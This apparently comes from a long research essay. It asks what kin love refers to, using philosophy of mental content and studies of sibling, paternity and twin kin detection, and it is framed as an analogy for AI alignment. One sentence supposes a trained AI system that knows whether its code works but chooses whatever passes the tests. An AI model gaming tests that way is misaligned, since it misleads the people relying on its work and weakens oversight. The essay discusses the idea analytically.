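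Turner's reply weakens the charge that loving parents are misaligned with what selection favoured. Anyone who counts their love for silicon children as a failure has to choose a narrow reading of what selection favoured, and the ancestral record does not support that reading over the wider one. But the reply equally weakens the idea that kin love is aimed at genes. People usually argue for that idea by saying that selection favoured help for people who share our genes, so genes must be what the love is about. If the record doesn't support genes over the wider target, the first premise of that argument is unsupported.

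Parents' reactions to the silicon case would be evidence about their values whatever the target was. If their love survived the loss of every strand of DNA, it did not refer to shared DNA alone. But the case doesn't distinguish between the other candidates, because a daughter who moves to silicon still descends from the same parents, still has the role of daughter and is presumably still the same person. A better case would start with a stranger. Suppose Claire had moved to silicon years before Tony heard of her, and he learned of the switch from old hospital records. If he still called her "Sis", shared DNA, childhood cues and attachment to her would all explain this poorly, leaving descent or the role that custom attaches to it.

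These reactions are imagined and depend on what people think a move to silicon would be. A mother who believes the process kills her daughter and leaves a recording would grieve, but her grief would reflect a belief about survival and might have nothing to do with genomes.

Turner's reply also does not change the likely response to the offer of death and replacement. Most people would presumably refuse even if the replacement promised to spread their pattern in silicon as well as in DNA, so they do not maximize either kind of fitness. But someone can care about a thing without wanting as much of it as possible. For example, a father may care that his daughter is his own without wanting a hundred more children.

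### Flies, food and small dark things

Philosophers faced Turner's problem decades earlier, when they tried to explain how a mental state can be about anything. Their standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, and flies are food, so a signal in the frog's brain could represent food, flies, or anything small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot determine which. If every fly in the frog's pond is small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving there is a fly, then a disposition to snap at flies is exactly as useful as a disposition to snap at small, dark, moving things.

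What a mental state refers to determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that swallows a pellet has made an error if the signal meant "fly", but not if it meant "small, dark, moving thing". Whether Joan's mind made an error about Jessica likewise depends on what kin love refers to.

*Darwin and Disjunction* replies to Fodor that a mental state solves an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists could not state the generalizations of foraging theory without those descriptions. By this reasoning, "relatedness" describes the function of kin detection better than "shared home" does, because it explains why help for a cousin is worth less than help for a sibling. This reasoning does not settle the case of the silicon children, however, because Hamilton's rule (rb > c) has no term for nucleotides.

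A related difficulty is determining which cause in a chain a representation is about. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why a mental state is about a snake rather than the snake-shaped impression on the retina. This is the problem of distal content, where "distal" means far from the mind in the chain and "proximal" means close to it. For kin, the chain might begin when a woman gives birth and nurses the baby. Light from the scene reaches the eyes of her older child, whose kinship index for the baby then rises. The index could represent the fact that the children share a mother, the nursing, or the pattern of light.

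Many proposed solutions rely on biological function. Karen Neander defines the function of an organism's part as whatever earlier parts of that type did that increased their bearers' inclusive fitness and so caused selection to favour them. A part can have a function without performing it. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. This is useful for a theory of representation, because a state with the function of tracking something can also misrepresent it.

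Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On his strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold given the state and normal background circumstances. His test case was an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where it can live. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead it up to its death. The magnets may then have misrepresented where the safe sediment is, or they may have correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Selection favoured them for indicating both, since they indicated the sediment's location by indicating the field.

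Adding a second sense would not help, because the state could then represent "this field or that light". Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant feature, no fixed list of nearby signs can replace that feature as what the state represents. In Stephen Stich's summary of the theory, conditioning makes an internal state cause a movement because of what the state indicates, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function.

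Under Dretske's requirement, a fixed kin detector with two inputs would represent only something like "nursed by my mother or long in my house". An adult's idea of a sister is different, because people can also learn who their sisters are from parish registers, confessions and DNA tests. The main objection is that the requirement seems to deny definite content to innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general rule. Critics also dispute whether learning solves the problem. The demand for certainty is also a problem for kin, since growing up with someone has never guaranteed a blood relationship.

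Ruth Millikan looked instead at the systems that use a representation, which she called its consumers. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. The frog's signal means food, because darting the tongue helped the frog's ancestors when it caught food. The consumers of the kinship index control who gets help, and this helped spread the helper's genes when the recipient was a relative. On Millikan's theory, the index therefore represents relatedness, and Joan's index was wrong about Jessica for 55 years.

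Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to look for it. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state that red triggers in the kimu means "no snorf here" and that nothing in their brains represents red. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts what her theory implies, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

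Similarly, a man might simply like the people he grew up with and have no concept of descent. It would be strange to say that he represents them as blood relatives.

Neander's own theory avoids this result for perception. A perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and selection can only favor a sensitivity that the system had. The frog's eyes do not respond to nutrition, so the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". To rule out the pattern on the retina as what the signal represents, Neander adds that the system responds to nearby causes as a means of responding to distant ones, and not the other way round. If the same account applies to kin, the index would represent events in the world such as nursing or living together, since no part of the mechanism responds to genes.

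The theory implies that a family makes no error in loving a switched baby as kin, provided they really did raise her. Critics also argue that the theory can't explain how people judge distance from visual cues that are only statistically related to it. This objection matters for kinship because a shared home doesn't cause relatedness and often only accompanies it.

Fodor preferred a theory that does not use selection. A fox at a distance sometimes makes people think "dog". On Fodor's account, this happens only because dogs make people think "dog". If dogs stopped prompting the thought, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still prompt it if foxes no longer fooled anyone, so the thought is about dogs. An adult's thought of a sister seems to work similarly, because a forged DNA report can prompt it only by passing for evidence of a real sister. By contrast, sisters raise a simple kin detector's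 index only because they shared the home. Unrelated housemates would raise it even if no sister ever had, so the index would represent housemates.

The objection to Fodor is that his theory is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring worry that such theories assume meaning while trying to explain where it comes from. A critic can ask why the fox's ability to cause the thought "dog" would depend on the dog's ability to cause it, unless the thinker already means "dog" by that thought.

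Millikan's theory implies that a kin detector working from fixed cues represents relatedness, while the other three theories imply that it represents the cues. Manolo Martínez suggested that the frog's signal instead represents the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, roughly "fly". The counterpart for kin might be "family member", since families explain why common descent, a shared home and a mother's care so often coincide. This idea resembles the natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell describe. But according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing, so no single theory can settle what a kin detector represents.

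In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) objects that theories that define a mental state's content by what it tracks, such as those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, have difficulty allowing for errors that everyone makes in the same way every time. Colour experience may be such an error, if physical objects have no colours. Feelings about relatives could involve one as well. If people feel that their relatives share an essence in the blood, and there is no such essence, these theories would tend to imply that the feelings represent genes or housemates instead, and are therefore accurate.

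### Function and motive

Even if Millikan is right and Joan's kinship index represented Jessica as a blood relative, it does not follow that Joan wanted a blood relative. *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences* separates ultimate explanations of why a behaviour exists from proximate explanations of how it works, and warns that some research on human behaviour has confused them. The spread of genes through help for relatives is an ultimate explanation of kin love, while Joan's reasons for staying close to Jessica are part of a proximate explanation.

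The word "altruism" has caused similar trouble. Sober (2010), in *Did evolution make us psychological egoists?*, notes that biologists use it for behaviour that raises the fitness of others and lowers the organism's own, but in ordinary speech it describes a motive. An organism with no mind could be altruistic in the biologists' sense. Even Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, supposes for the sake of argument that a history of selection explains what fly-snapping is for. If a frog intends to catch a fly, that intention would still have its own object, which distinguishes it from an intention to sit in the sun.

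Some philosophers derive the content of desires from selection, but even they need not conclude that people desire fitness. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) assigns each component of an organism a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. A heart performs its function when it pumps blood, even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. Similarly, thirst succeeds when it gets water into the body, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing the drinker any good. On this account, the wish to protect a sister would succeed when she is safe, whether or not she ever has children.

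This rules out fitness as the object of the wish but doesn't settle which of the five candidates is right. When Tony protects Jessica, the same act protects a housemate, someone in the role of sister and one particular woman. Another problem is that some wishes have no history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, and a wish to find a full sibling in a DNA database is nearly as new. Papineau could answer that new desires combine older concepts, but he would still have to explain what the concept of a sibling refers to.

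Swampman is a problem for any attempt to infer motives from evolutionary history alone. A chance copy of Joan would have no evolutionary history, so standard theories of this kind imply that it would have no desires and love no one, even while it hugged Claire exactly as Joan does. Many people find this very hard to believe. Some defenders of the theories reply that this intuition is mistaken, like the once natural thought that water could exist without being H₂O.

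Whether a person's mind detects kinship is separate from whether the person values it. A man's kinship index may track relatedness well in most cases even though he cares nothing about relatedness. If he learns that his brother was adopted, he may find the news interesting but feel the same about him as before. An adopted woman may have no childhood cues for her biological mother and still spend years searching for her. A trained AI system could resemble the man. Part of its network might accurately represent whether its code works, while the system chooses whatever passes the tests.

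Telling people whether they are related is useful here because it can affect their feelings without going through the kin detector. A DNA result does not alter the years that two people spent in the same house, so a kinship index that depends only on childhood cues should not change. If their feelings change anyway, something besides those cues must be involved.

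## Studies of the cues that produce kin feeling

Biologists can test how an animal recognises its relatives by moving newborns between litters. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes such experiments on Belding's ground squirrels. Adults that had grown up together showed equally little aggression towards each other whether or not they were related. Sisters that had grown up apart were also less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females were, and later work suggests that they recognised a similar smell. The squirrels therefore use at least two kinds of cue.

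Nobody can ethically swap human babies to see what happens, so research on people relies on differences that already exist between families.

### Two cues for siblings

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested the two best-studied human cues. The first, which they call maternal perinatal association, is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Younger siblings can't use this cue to recognise older ones, because they were not yet alive when the older ones were babies. The second cue is the number of years two children live in the same home. Lieberman and colleagues predicted that the mind would rely on shared residence mainly when the maternal care cue was missing.

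More than 600 people, most of them young adults, answered questions about their families and completed one or more of four measures:

- **Altruism.** 154 people reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. They described 287 siblings in all.
- **Moral opposition to incest.** 186 people ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they did not know. The analysis used the 74 who had exactly one sibling of the opposite sex.
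- **Rated disgust.** 455 people rated how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with their own sibling. Most women gave the highest possible rating, so the analysis used only the 191 men.
- **Ranked disgust.** 375 people ranked eight acts, some of which involved sexual contact with a relative. The analysis used the 243 who had exactly one sibling of the opposite sex.

The table gives the correlation between years of shared residence and each measure. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

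| Measure | Maternal care cue absent | Maternal care cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Ranked disgust | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Rated disgust, men | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

Among people without the maternal care cue, those who had lived with a sibling for longer were more altruistic towards that sibling and more averse to incest. Shared residence accounted for about 17% of the variation in altruism (0.41 squared). Among people with the cue, extra years made no reliable difference, and altruism was high even towards siblings who had shared the home only briefly. Altruism averaged 8.49 with the cue and 6.97 without it, on a scale from 0 to 16. People without the cue reached the level of those with it after about 14 to 18 years of living with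 the sibling.

Lieberman and colleagues explain this by the reliability of the cues. Someone who has seen their mother nurse a baby already has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling, and another year in the same house adds little. Only older siblings can have both cues, and the data from the 128 pairs in which an older sibling described a younger one fit this explanation. The maternal care cue's correlation with altruism fell from 0.32 to 0.22 after adjustment for shared residence, while shared residence's correlation with altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after adjustment for the maternal care cue.

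A weakness of the study is that its measure of maternal care includes a belief about kinship. The researchers did not record what the children had seen. They counted the cue as present if a respondent had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. Tony would therefore have counted as having the cue for Jessica before his DNA test but not afterwards, although nothing he saw as a child had changed. Lieberman and colleagues did find that living together from birth and certainty about the mother predicted altruism better in combination than either did alone, so the belief alone does not explain the result.

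### From two cues to one index

The mind could regulate altruism towards siblings and sexual aversion to them separately. Lieberman and colleagues infer that both depend on a single kinship index, partly because all four measures showed the same pattern. Shared residence mattered only when the maternal care cue was absent, that is, when the older child had not seen the mother with the baby. If each cue acted directly on altruism, ten years together should increase it by the same amount with or without the maternal care cue, which is not what they found. They conclude that something in the mind first combines the cues into one estimate, which then regulates both responses.

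The researchers also checked whether shared residence was a proxy for something else, such as a stable or traditional family. If it were, living with a sibling of the same sex should also predict moral opposition to incest, but that correlation was −0.01. Living with a sibling for longer also didn't predict how generous people considered themselves in general.

The argument for a single index is plausible but incomplete, because two separate mechanisms would produce the same table if they combined the cues by the same rule. They might well have evolved the same rule, since both depend on an estimate of relatedness. The evidence is weakest for moral opposition, where the difference between the two groups could easily have arisen by chance.

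A more basic limitation is that a cue can cause a feeling about something else. The smell of smoke makes people run out of a building, but they are afraid of the fire. A brother might become more willing to give his sister a kidney with each year they live together. He may value the cue, his belief that she is his sister, the fact that she is his sister, or her in particular, since he has had more time to become attached to her. All four possibilities predict a positive correlation between time living together and altruism, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

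### Replications

Sznycer and colleagues repeated the altruism study with two samples from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and the Caribbean island of Dominica. The Dominica sample came from a village where about half the homes had electricity and most people grew some of their own food. An interviewer asked 86 villagers whether they would give a sibling half of their payment for taking part, care for the sibling in sickness, or serve some of the sibling's jail sentence.

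When the maternal care cue was absent, the correlation between shared residence and altruism ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 in five of the samples. It was 0.19 in Argentina, where respondents described one sibling and answered a single question about helping. When the cue was present, no sample showed a reliable correlation. Seeing one's father with a newborn had no detectable effect beyond that of seeing one's mother, although some of these comparisons involved few people.

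These results make it unlikely that the 2007 pattern was a fluke. But the first Californian sample has the same age range, average age and spread of ages as the 2007 altruism sample, so the two probably overlap. Lieberman also worked on both studies. Sznycer and colleagues caution that the populations share European cultural influences, and that more distant societies would better test whether the mechanism is universal.

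### Siblings whom people know to be unrelated

Step-siblings and adoptive siblings can live together for years while knowing that they share no parent. If living together still affects their feelings, the cue has an influence even when people know they are not genetic siblings. Lieberman and colleagues examined this in the supplement to their 2007 study.

Among 22 pairs in which someone described an older step-sibling or adoptive sibling, shared residence correlated with altruism at 0.38. It correlated with men's rated disgust at 0.47 in 16 pairs, and with ranked disgust at 0.22 in only 8. The correlations were similar for younger step-siblings and adoptive siblings, at 0.43 for altruism and 0.40 for rated disgust, but came from 7 and 11 pairs. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the kin detection system prevails when it conflicts with belief.

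The samples are too small to support much confidence. With 22 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be absent or strong. The p-values of 0.04 for altruism and 0.03 for men's disgust come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction as evidence. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double them to 0.08 and 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

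An earlier paper, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003), reported a stronger correlation, 0.61, among 13 people whose only siblings of the opposite sex were step-siblings or adoptive siblings. Those who had lived with these siblings for longer judged incest between other people's siblings to be more wrong. However, the paper's 186 respondents appear to be the same people who ranked the 19 acts in the 2007 study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

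Even a large sample of this kind would not show whether knowledge matters. Suppose that learning a sibling is adopted always reduces altruism by two points, however long the siblings have lived together. Adoptive siblings who shared a home for longer would still be more altruistic, and the correlation between time together and altruism would be as high as if nobody had known. To measure the effect of knowledge, researchers have to compare people who lived together for the same length of time but differ in whether they believe they are related.

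The 2007 supplement includes a comparison of this kind for people describing older siblings. Believing that a sibling was a closer relative still predicted altruism after adjustment for shared residence, with a correlation of 0.29. Shared residence predicted altruism only weakly after adjustment for belief, with a correlation of 0.12. For the three incest measures, shared residence continued to predict all of them, while belief had no reliable effect on any after adjustment for shared residence.

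Sznycer and colleagues also found that known relatedness predicted altruism after they adjusted for both cues and the siblings' age difference. For people without the maternal care cue, their estimates imply that knowing someone was a full sibling rather than a step-sibling made roughly as much difference to altruism as 17 years of living together in the combined data from Belgium and one Californian sample. In the data from Hawaii and the other Californian sample, the equivalent was about 8 years. These figures are based on rounded coefficients, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the cue of living together simply overrides what people know.

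Half-siblings, however, provide evidence that altruism depends on more than known relatedness. They are equally related whether they share a mother or a father, but normally only those who share a mother provide the maternal care cue. Respondents were as altruistic towards younger half-siblings on their mother's side as towards younger full siblings. They were much less altruistic towards younger half-siblings on their father's side, whom they treated about the same as step-siblings. If known relatedness were all that mattered, both kinds of half-sibling should have received the same help, and less than full siblings. The groups were small, with 15 to 32 half-siblings of each kind in each combined data set.

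Altruism thus seems to respond both to cues and to what people know. It is less clear why known relatedness matters. According to Lieberman and colleagues, people's reports about kinship are genetically correct in 95–98% of cases in populations like the one they studied, so the questionnaires can't separate the effect of believing someone is a sibling from the effect of actual relatedness. Full siblings may also look more alike, and their parents may expect them to help each other more.

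If belief changed the kinship index, it should affect both altruism and sexual aversion. Perhaps belief affects altruism by a separate route, such as a sense of what one owes to family, while the index continues to depend on childhood cues. The samples are small enough that chance could also explain much of the difference between the altruism and aversion results.

### Kibbutz classmates and Taiwanese brides

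In 1891, the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. Much of the evidence comes from two unusual ways of raising children.

Until the early 1980s, children of the same age in most Israeli kibbutzim (collective communities) ate, studied, bathed and slept together in a children's house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same peer group. He took this as strong support for Westermarck, because the children were not related and, he said, their parents would have liked them to marry.

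Shor, who had taken part in the dispute that followed, reviews it in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2015). In 1985 Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data and found about as many marriages within peer groups as one would expect by chance, given how many other partners were available. Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction, because many people who grew up on a kibbutz met their partners during army service or later, and people often don't marry those they were attracted to as teenagers.

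Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half described moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none described aversion. Many said they had not acted on their feelings because a failed romance could damage the group. Critics objected that people might exaggerate past attraction to please an interviewer, and that some of the younger participants had spent more time with their families than earlier generations had. Shor and Simchai replied that everyone in the sample had lived in a children's house until at least age six, and that kibbutz norms gave people more reason to hide attraction than to invent it. Shor accepts that the study had no comparison group. The interviewees may have been less attracted to their peers than to other people, which would fit a weaker version of Westermarck's idea.

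Lieberman and Lobel collected questionnaires from 49 people who had grown up on kibbutzim, and concluded that shared residence had increased both altruism and sexual aversion. By Shor's account, men found the idea of sex with a female peer less appealing the longer they had lived with her, as Westermarck would predict, but women found sex with a male peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him. The participants were also describing their current feelings as adults, which may differ from what they felt as adolescents.

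Respondents judged sex between a brother and sister much more harshly than sex between kibbutz classmates, although classmates had spent more time together. Shor regards this as evidence that time together is not enough to produce aversion. But siblings also know they are related, grow up with a taboo against incest, and may have seen their mother care for the younger child, and any of these could explain the difference.

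The Taiwanese evidence comes from what anthropologists call minor marriages. Some families in China and Taiwan adopted a baby or young girl and raised her to marry their son. According to Lieberman and colleagues' 2003 summary of Arthur Wolf's research, these couples divorced more often and had fewer children than other couples. The effect was clearest when the couple had lived together during the first three years of life.

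These marriages test the cue better than the kibbutz does in one respect. Everyone knew that the couple were unrelated, custom encouraged the marriage, and the families wanted the couple to have children. If Wolf's explanation is right, growing up together reduced desire anyway. Sznycer and colleagues add that a 2009 analysis of the Taiwanese records found that the maternal care cue and shared residence together accounted for the pattern of births. But divorce and birth rates are indirect measures of desire, and a girl adopted as a future daughter-in-law might have had other reasons to be unhappy in the marriage.

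Wolf's findings and the step-sibling results suggest that sexual aversion depends more on cues than on known facts, though this does not mean that the aversion is about the cues.

### Cues to fatherhood

A woman who gives birth to a child has little reason to doubt that it is hers, but a man must rely on less direct evidence. Two possible cues are the child's resemblance to him and his belief that his partner has been faithful. Billingsley, Antfolk and colleagues (2018), in *Cues to paternity*, tested these cues in 390 Finnish fathers and an online sample of 700 people. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a possible cue predicted how much fathers invested in a child. Billingsley and colleagues argued that a real kinship cue should also predict aversion to sex with a daughter. They found strong support for perceived fidelity and much weaker support for resemblance.

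The additional test helps to exclude a simpler explanation. A man who suspects his partner of an affair may spend less on her children because he is angry with her, without judging who their father is. It is harder to see why that anger would make him less averse to sex with her daughter.

Perceived fidelity, unlike a shared home, is a belief about events that determine paternity. A man who invests less in a child after discovering an affair may be reasoning about whether the child is his. His behavior fits equally well whether he values the child actually being his or only his own confidence that the child is.

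Resemblance is a less reliable cue than it seems, since people often see a likeness because they already believe in the relationship. *Human Kin Detection* (Bressan and Kramer, 2015) reports that even neutral observers judging strangers are strongly influenced by whether they think the strangers are related. Family members may also have reasons to point out a likeness. *Almost all unmarried pregnant women say that the fetus resembles the father* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study that asked expectant parents at an ultrasound examination whom the fetus resembled. Among unmarried women, 93% said the father, as did 68% of married women and 47% of married men, although an ultrasound image offers no valid way to tell. A man who relied on such remarks would be accepting a false cue, even if no one meant to deceive him.

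Resemblance may also affect care for reasons unrelated to paternity. *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Brazilian, Russian, and American Families*, based on a 2019 survey of 1,215 people, found that parents and grandparents were more willing to care for children who resembled either parent. A child's mother is rarely in doubt, so resemblance to her would not normally provide useful information about kinship, and people may simply feel warmer toward a familiar face.

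### Paternity certainty and perceived kindness

Uncertainty about fatherhood can accumulate over generations. A mother's mother is related to her grandchild through two births, whereas a father's father is related through two father-child links, either of which might not be biological. If relatives help less when kinship is less certain, grandchildren should on average find their father's father the least kind of their grandparents.

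Kuba and Flegr tested this prediction in *The Evolutionary Roots of Familial Altruism*, published in July 2025. Kara-Yakoubian reported on the study in February 2026 in *Relatives with lower paternity uncertainty are perceived as kinder*. The study used answers from 9,128 people recruited through a Facebook page for Czech and Slovak volunteers. As part of a much longer questionnaire, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much they agreed that each relative was kinder than other people.

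| Relative | Uncertain links through a father | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0 | 3.68 |
| Mother's mother | 0 | 3.63 |
| Mother's father | 1 | 3.48 |
| Father | 1 | 3.41 |
| Father's mother | 1 | 3.40 |
| Father's father | 2 | 3.30 |

Ratings fell as paternity uncertainty rose, but the differences were small. The average fell by about 0.15 standard deviations from no uncertain links to one, and by another 0.08 from one to two. The relative's position in the family and the participant's age and sex together explained 1.4% of the variation in ratings. Adding paternity uncertainty raised this to 1.5%.

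Sex may also explain part of the pattern, because people tend to see women as kinder, and both relatives with no uncertain links are women while the only one with two is a man. Comparing grandparents of the same sex avoids this problem. The mother's mother scored 0.23 points higher than the father's mother, and the mother's father scored 0.18 points higher than the father's father. These differences fit the prediction, but Kuba and Flegr acknowledge that researchers often explain such differences by the work women do to keep families in touch. A mother who visits her own parents more often than the father's would give her children more chances to experience her parents' kindness.

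Kuba and Flegr use step-relatives to address explanations based on social roles or stereotypes. Step-relatives have no genetic tie to the participant, and participants' ratings of them ranged only from 2.63 to 2.70. Kara-Yakoubian takes this as support for the view that genetic relatedness drives the differences in ratings, beyond the effects of roles or stereotypes. The comparison supports that view less strongly, because a stepmother may not have the same role in keeping a family together as a mother does.

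Relatedness alone also does not predict the order of the ratings. Siblings averaged about 3.04, below every grandparent, although full siblings are twice as closely related as grandparents. Kuba and Flegr suggest that doubts about shared parentage may lower siblings' ratings, but rivalry and the different roles of grandparents and siblings are at least as plausible. The study measured how kind relatives seemed to other people, not whether the relatives doubted their kinship or what they would do if the doubt were removed.

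Relatives by infidelity are the reverse of step-siblings, because they share genes but may never have shared a home. *Family ties*, a study of help between households, found that kinship through infidelity was associated with less aid. One explanation is that the child usually lives with the mother, so the father's relatives have little opportunity to recognise the child as kin. Another is that the father's wife discourages him and his family from helping. Observations and interviews in the community gave some support to both. If the wife's objections are the main reason, some of the father's relatives may care about the child but still not help.

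## Studies of people who learn the facts about relatedness

People who receive unexpected news about their families undergo something close to a disclosure test, because the news doesn't change how they grew up. Researchers can't randomly assign such news, but they can interview people who have received it or ask others to imagine receiving it.

### An imagined mix-up in a laboratory

Bertamini and Lyons (2015), in *How Men and Women Respond to Hypothetical Parental Discovery*, used a science-fiction story to have people imagine learning that a baby's parentage was not what they expected. In the story, a disaster has left only the reader's own sex alive, and laboratories now create babies. The reader provides half of the child's genes and chooses an egg or sperm donor to provide the other half. On the day the baby arrives, the laboratory admits that it mixed up some samples. Some participants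 read that the baby did not carry their genes, while others read that the baby was genetically theirs but that the other half of its genes came from an unknown donor.

The story makes men and women equally uncertain about parenthood, because nobody is pregnant or has a partner who might have been unfaithful. Both versions also contain a careless laboratory and a disappointed parent, so annoyance at the mistake should not by itself produce a difference between them.

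The analysis covered 1,007 heterosexual adults, 343 men and 664 women, with an average age of 27. They rated from 1 to 10 how upset the news would make them and how much it would affect their relationship with the child.

| Respondents | Upset: baby not theirs | Upset: wrong donor | Effect on relationship: baby not theirs | Effect on relationship: wrong donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single men | 7.53 | 6.03 | 4.34 | 3.18 |
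| Men with partners | 7.00 | 5.59 | 4.41 | 2.98 |
| Single women | 8.05 | 6.18 | 3.96 | 3.22 |
| Women with partners | 8.34 | 6.38 | 4.60 | 2.52 |

Every group minded more when the baby was not genetically theirs. Across the sample, the difference was 0.67 standard deviations in how upset participants were and 0.59 in the effect they expected on the relationship. Participants who read that the baby was not theirs were also 0.40 standard deviations less willing to keep it. Women were somewhat more upset than men in both versions, but more willing to keep the baby.

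If men have evolved special defences against raising another man's child, losing a genetic link should matter more to them than to women. Bertamini and Lyons found no sign of this. They suggest that the story may have been too unrealistic to trigger such defences, or that men and women in similar situations react alike.

Participants expected modest damage. Even when the baby was unrelated, they rated the effect on the relationship below the middle of the scale on average, and women rated their willingness to keep the baby at about 8 out of 10. But people may predict their own reactions badly, especially to an event in a world without natural reproduction. The paper's figures also contain slips (the two groups it reports, of 505 and 408 people, add up to 913), so small differences in its averages deserve little weight.

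A larger limitation is that the laboratory calls on the first day, before parent and child have lived together. The answers suggest that people want a genetically related child when they are about to become parents, but they don't show how much that wish would weigh against ten years of raising the child. The wish also may not be specific to kinship, because people tend to favour whatever is connected with themselves, including their own names.

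### Twins who meet as adults

Twins separated by adoption as babies are in the opposite position to Tony and Jessica. They are full siblings or closer but have had almost none of the usual cues. From 1979, the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart invited such twins to about fifty hours of psychological and medical tests. In *Meeting one's twin*, Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003) analysed how close these twins felt to each other. The sample had 44 identical pairs and 33 fraternal pairs, plus a few individual twins and triplets. On average, the twins had been separated at eight months and met again about 37 years later.

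Each twin rated the other on a scale from 1, "closer than best friends", to 6, less close than most people one meets for the first time. They also rated the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. If a twin had several adoptive brothers, the researchers used the rating for the closest one, and they did the same for sisters. This choice favoured the adoptive siblings, but the twins still felt closer to each other.

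A kinship index that depended only on childhood cues would predict more closeness between the adoptive siblings than between the twins, since the adoptive siblings had shared a home for years and the twins for months. Contact between the twins was also only weakly correlated with closeness and familiarity, with correlations from −0.16 to 0.21 across six measures of time together or apart.

The sample probably overstates how well reunions go. Twins had to find each other and agree to take part, and pairs who disliked each other were less likely to do so. Reunions are also exciting, and twins who took the survey soon after meeting felt slightly closer than those who took it later. *Reflections on Twin Relationships* (Segal, 2012) reports that some pairs get on well at first and later become estranged. Segal suspects the cause is a marked change in one twin's life, such as marriage or religious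 conversion. Three earlier studies and one early case report covered 76 identical pairs in all. Of these, 40 had become close, 14 had not, and 22 were hard to judge.

Identical twins felt closer to each other than fraternal twins did, which could reflect either their true relatedness or what they believed about it. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share almost all their genes, so their r is about 1, compared with 0.5 for fraternal twins. The blood test results can't explain the difference in closeness, because they took several weeks. When the twins took part, only brother-sister pairs, who had to be fraternal, knew their type for certain. But the others could guess from their appearance. Twins' ratings of their physical resemblance correlated with their true type at 0.67, and those who saw more resemblance also felt closer.

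Resemblance might create closeness without any belief about kinship. Segal describes identical twins, one of whom grew up in the wrong family because of a hospital switch. They met at 20 because other people confused them, and were close friends for about a year before suspecting they might be twins. Neither a shared childhood nor a belief in kinship can explain that friendship. In a KCRW interview, Segal says reunited twins bond because they perceive shared traits and so see parts of themselves in each other.

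Even the basic difference between identical and fraternal twins may depend on how researchers measure it. In *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships*, parents reported that identical twins behaved no more positively and no less negatively towards each other than fraternal twins or other siblings did. Those parents reported mainly on behaviour they could observe, whereas reunited twins rated their own feelings.

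### Twins who are wrong about their type

Studying twins who are wrong about whether they are identical or fraternal could help show whether closeness depends on believed or actual relatedness. If it depends on belief, identical twins who think they are fraternal should feel no closer than fraternal twins do. If it depends on actual relatedness, perhaps through resemblance, they should feel as close as other identical twins.

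Parents are often wrong about whether their twins are identical. *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors* found that parents had wrongly classified 220 of 749 identical twins as fraternal when the twins were eight months old. Doctors cause many of these errors by assuming that two placentas mean fraternal twins, although about a third of identical pairs have two. Several researchers have compared misclassified twins with other twins to test whether identical twins are alike only because people treat them alike. Scarr and Carter-Saltzman (1979), for example, studied cognitive, personality and physical differences between adolescent twins whose type people often got wrong, but did not measure how close the twins were to each other.

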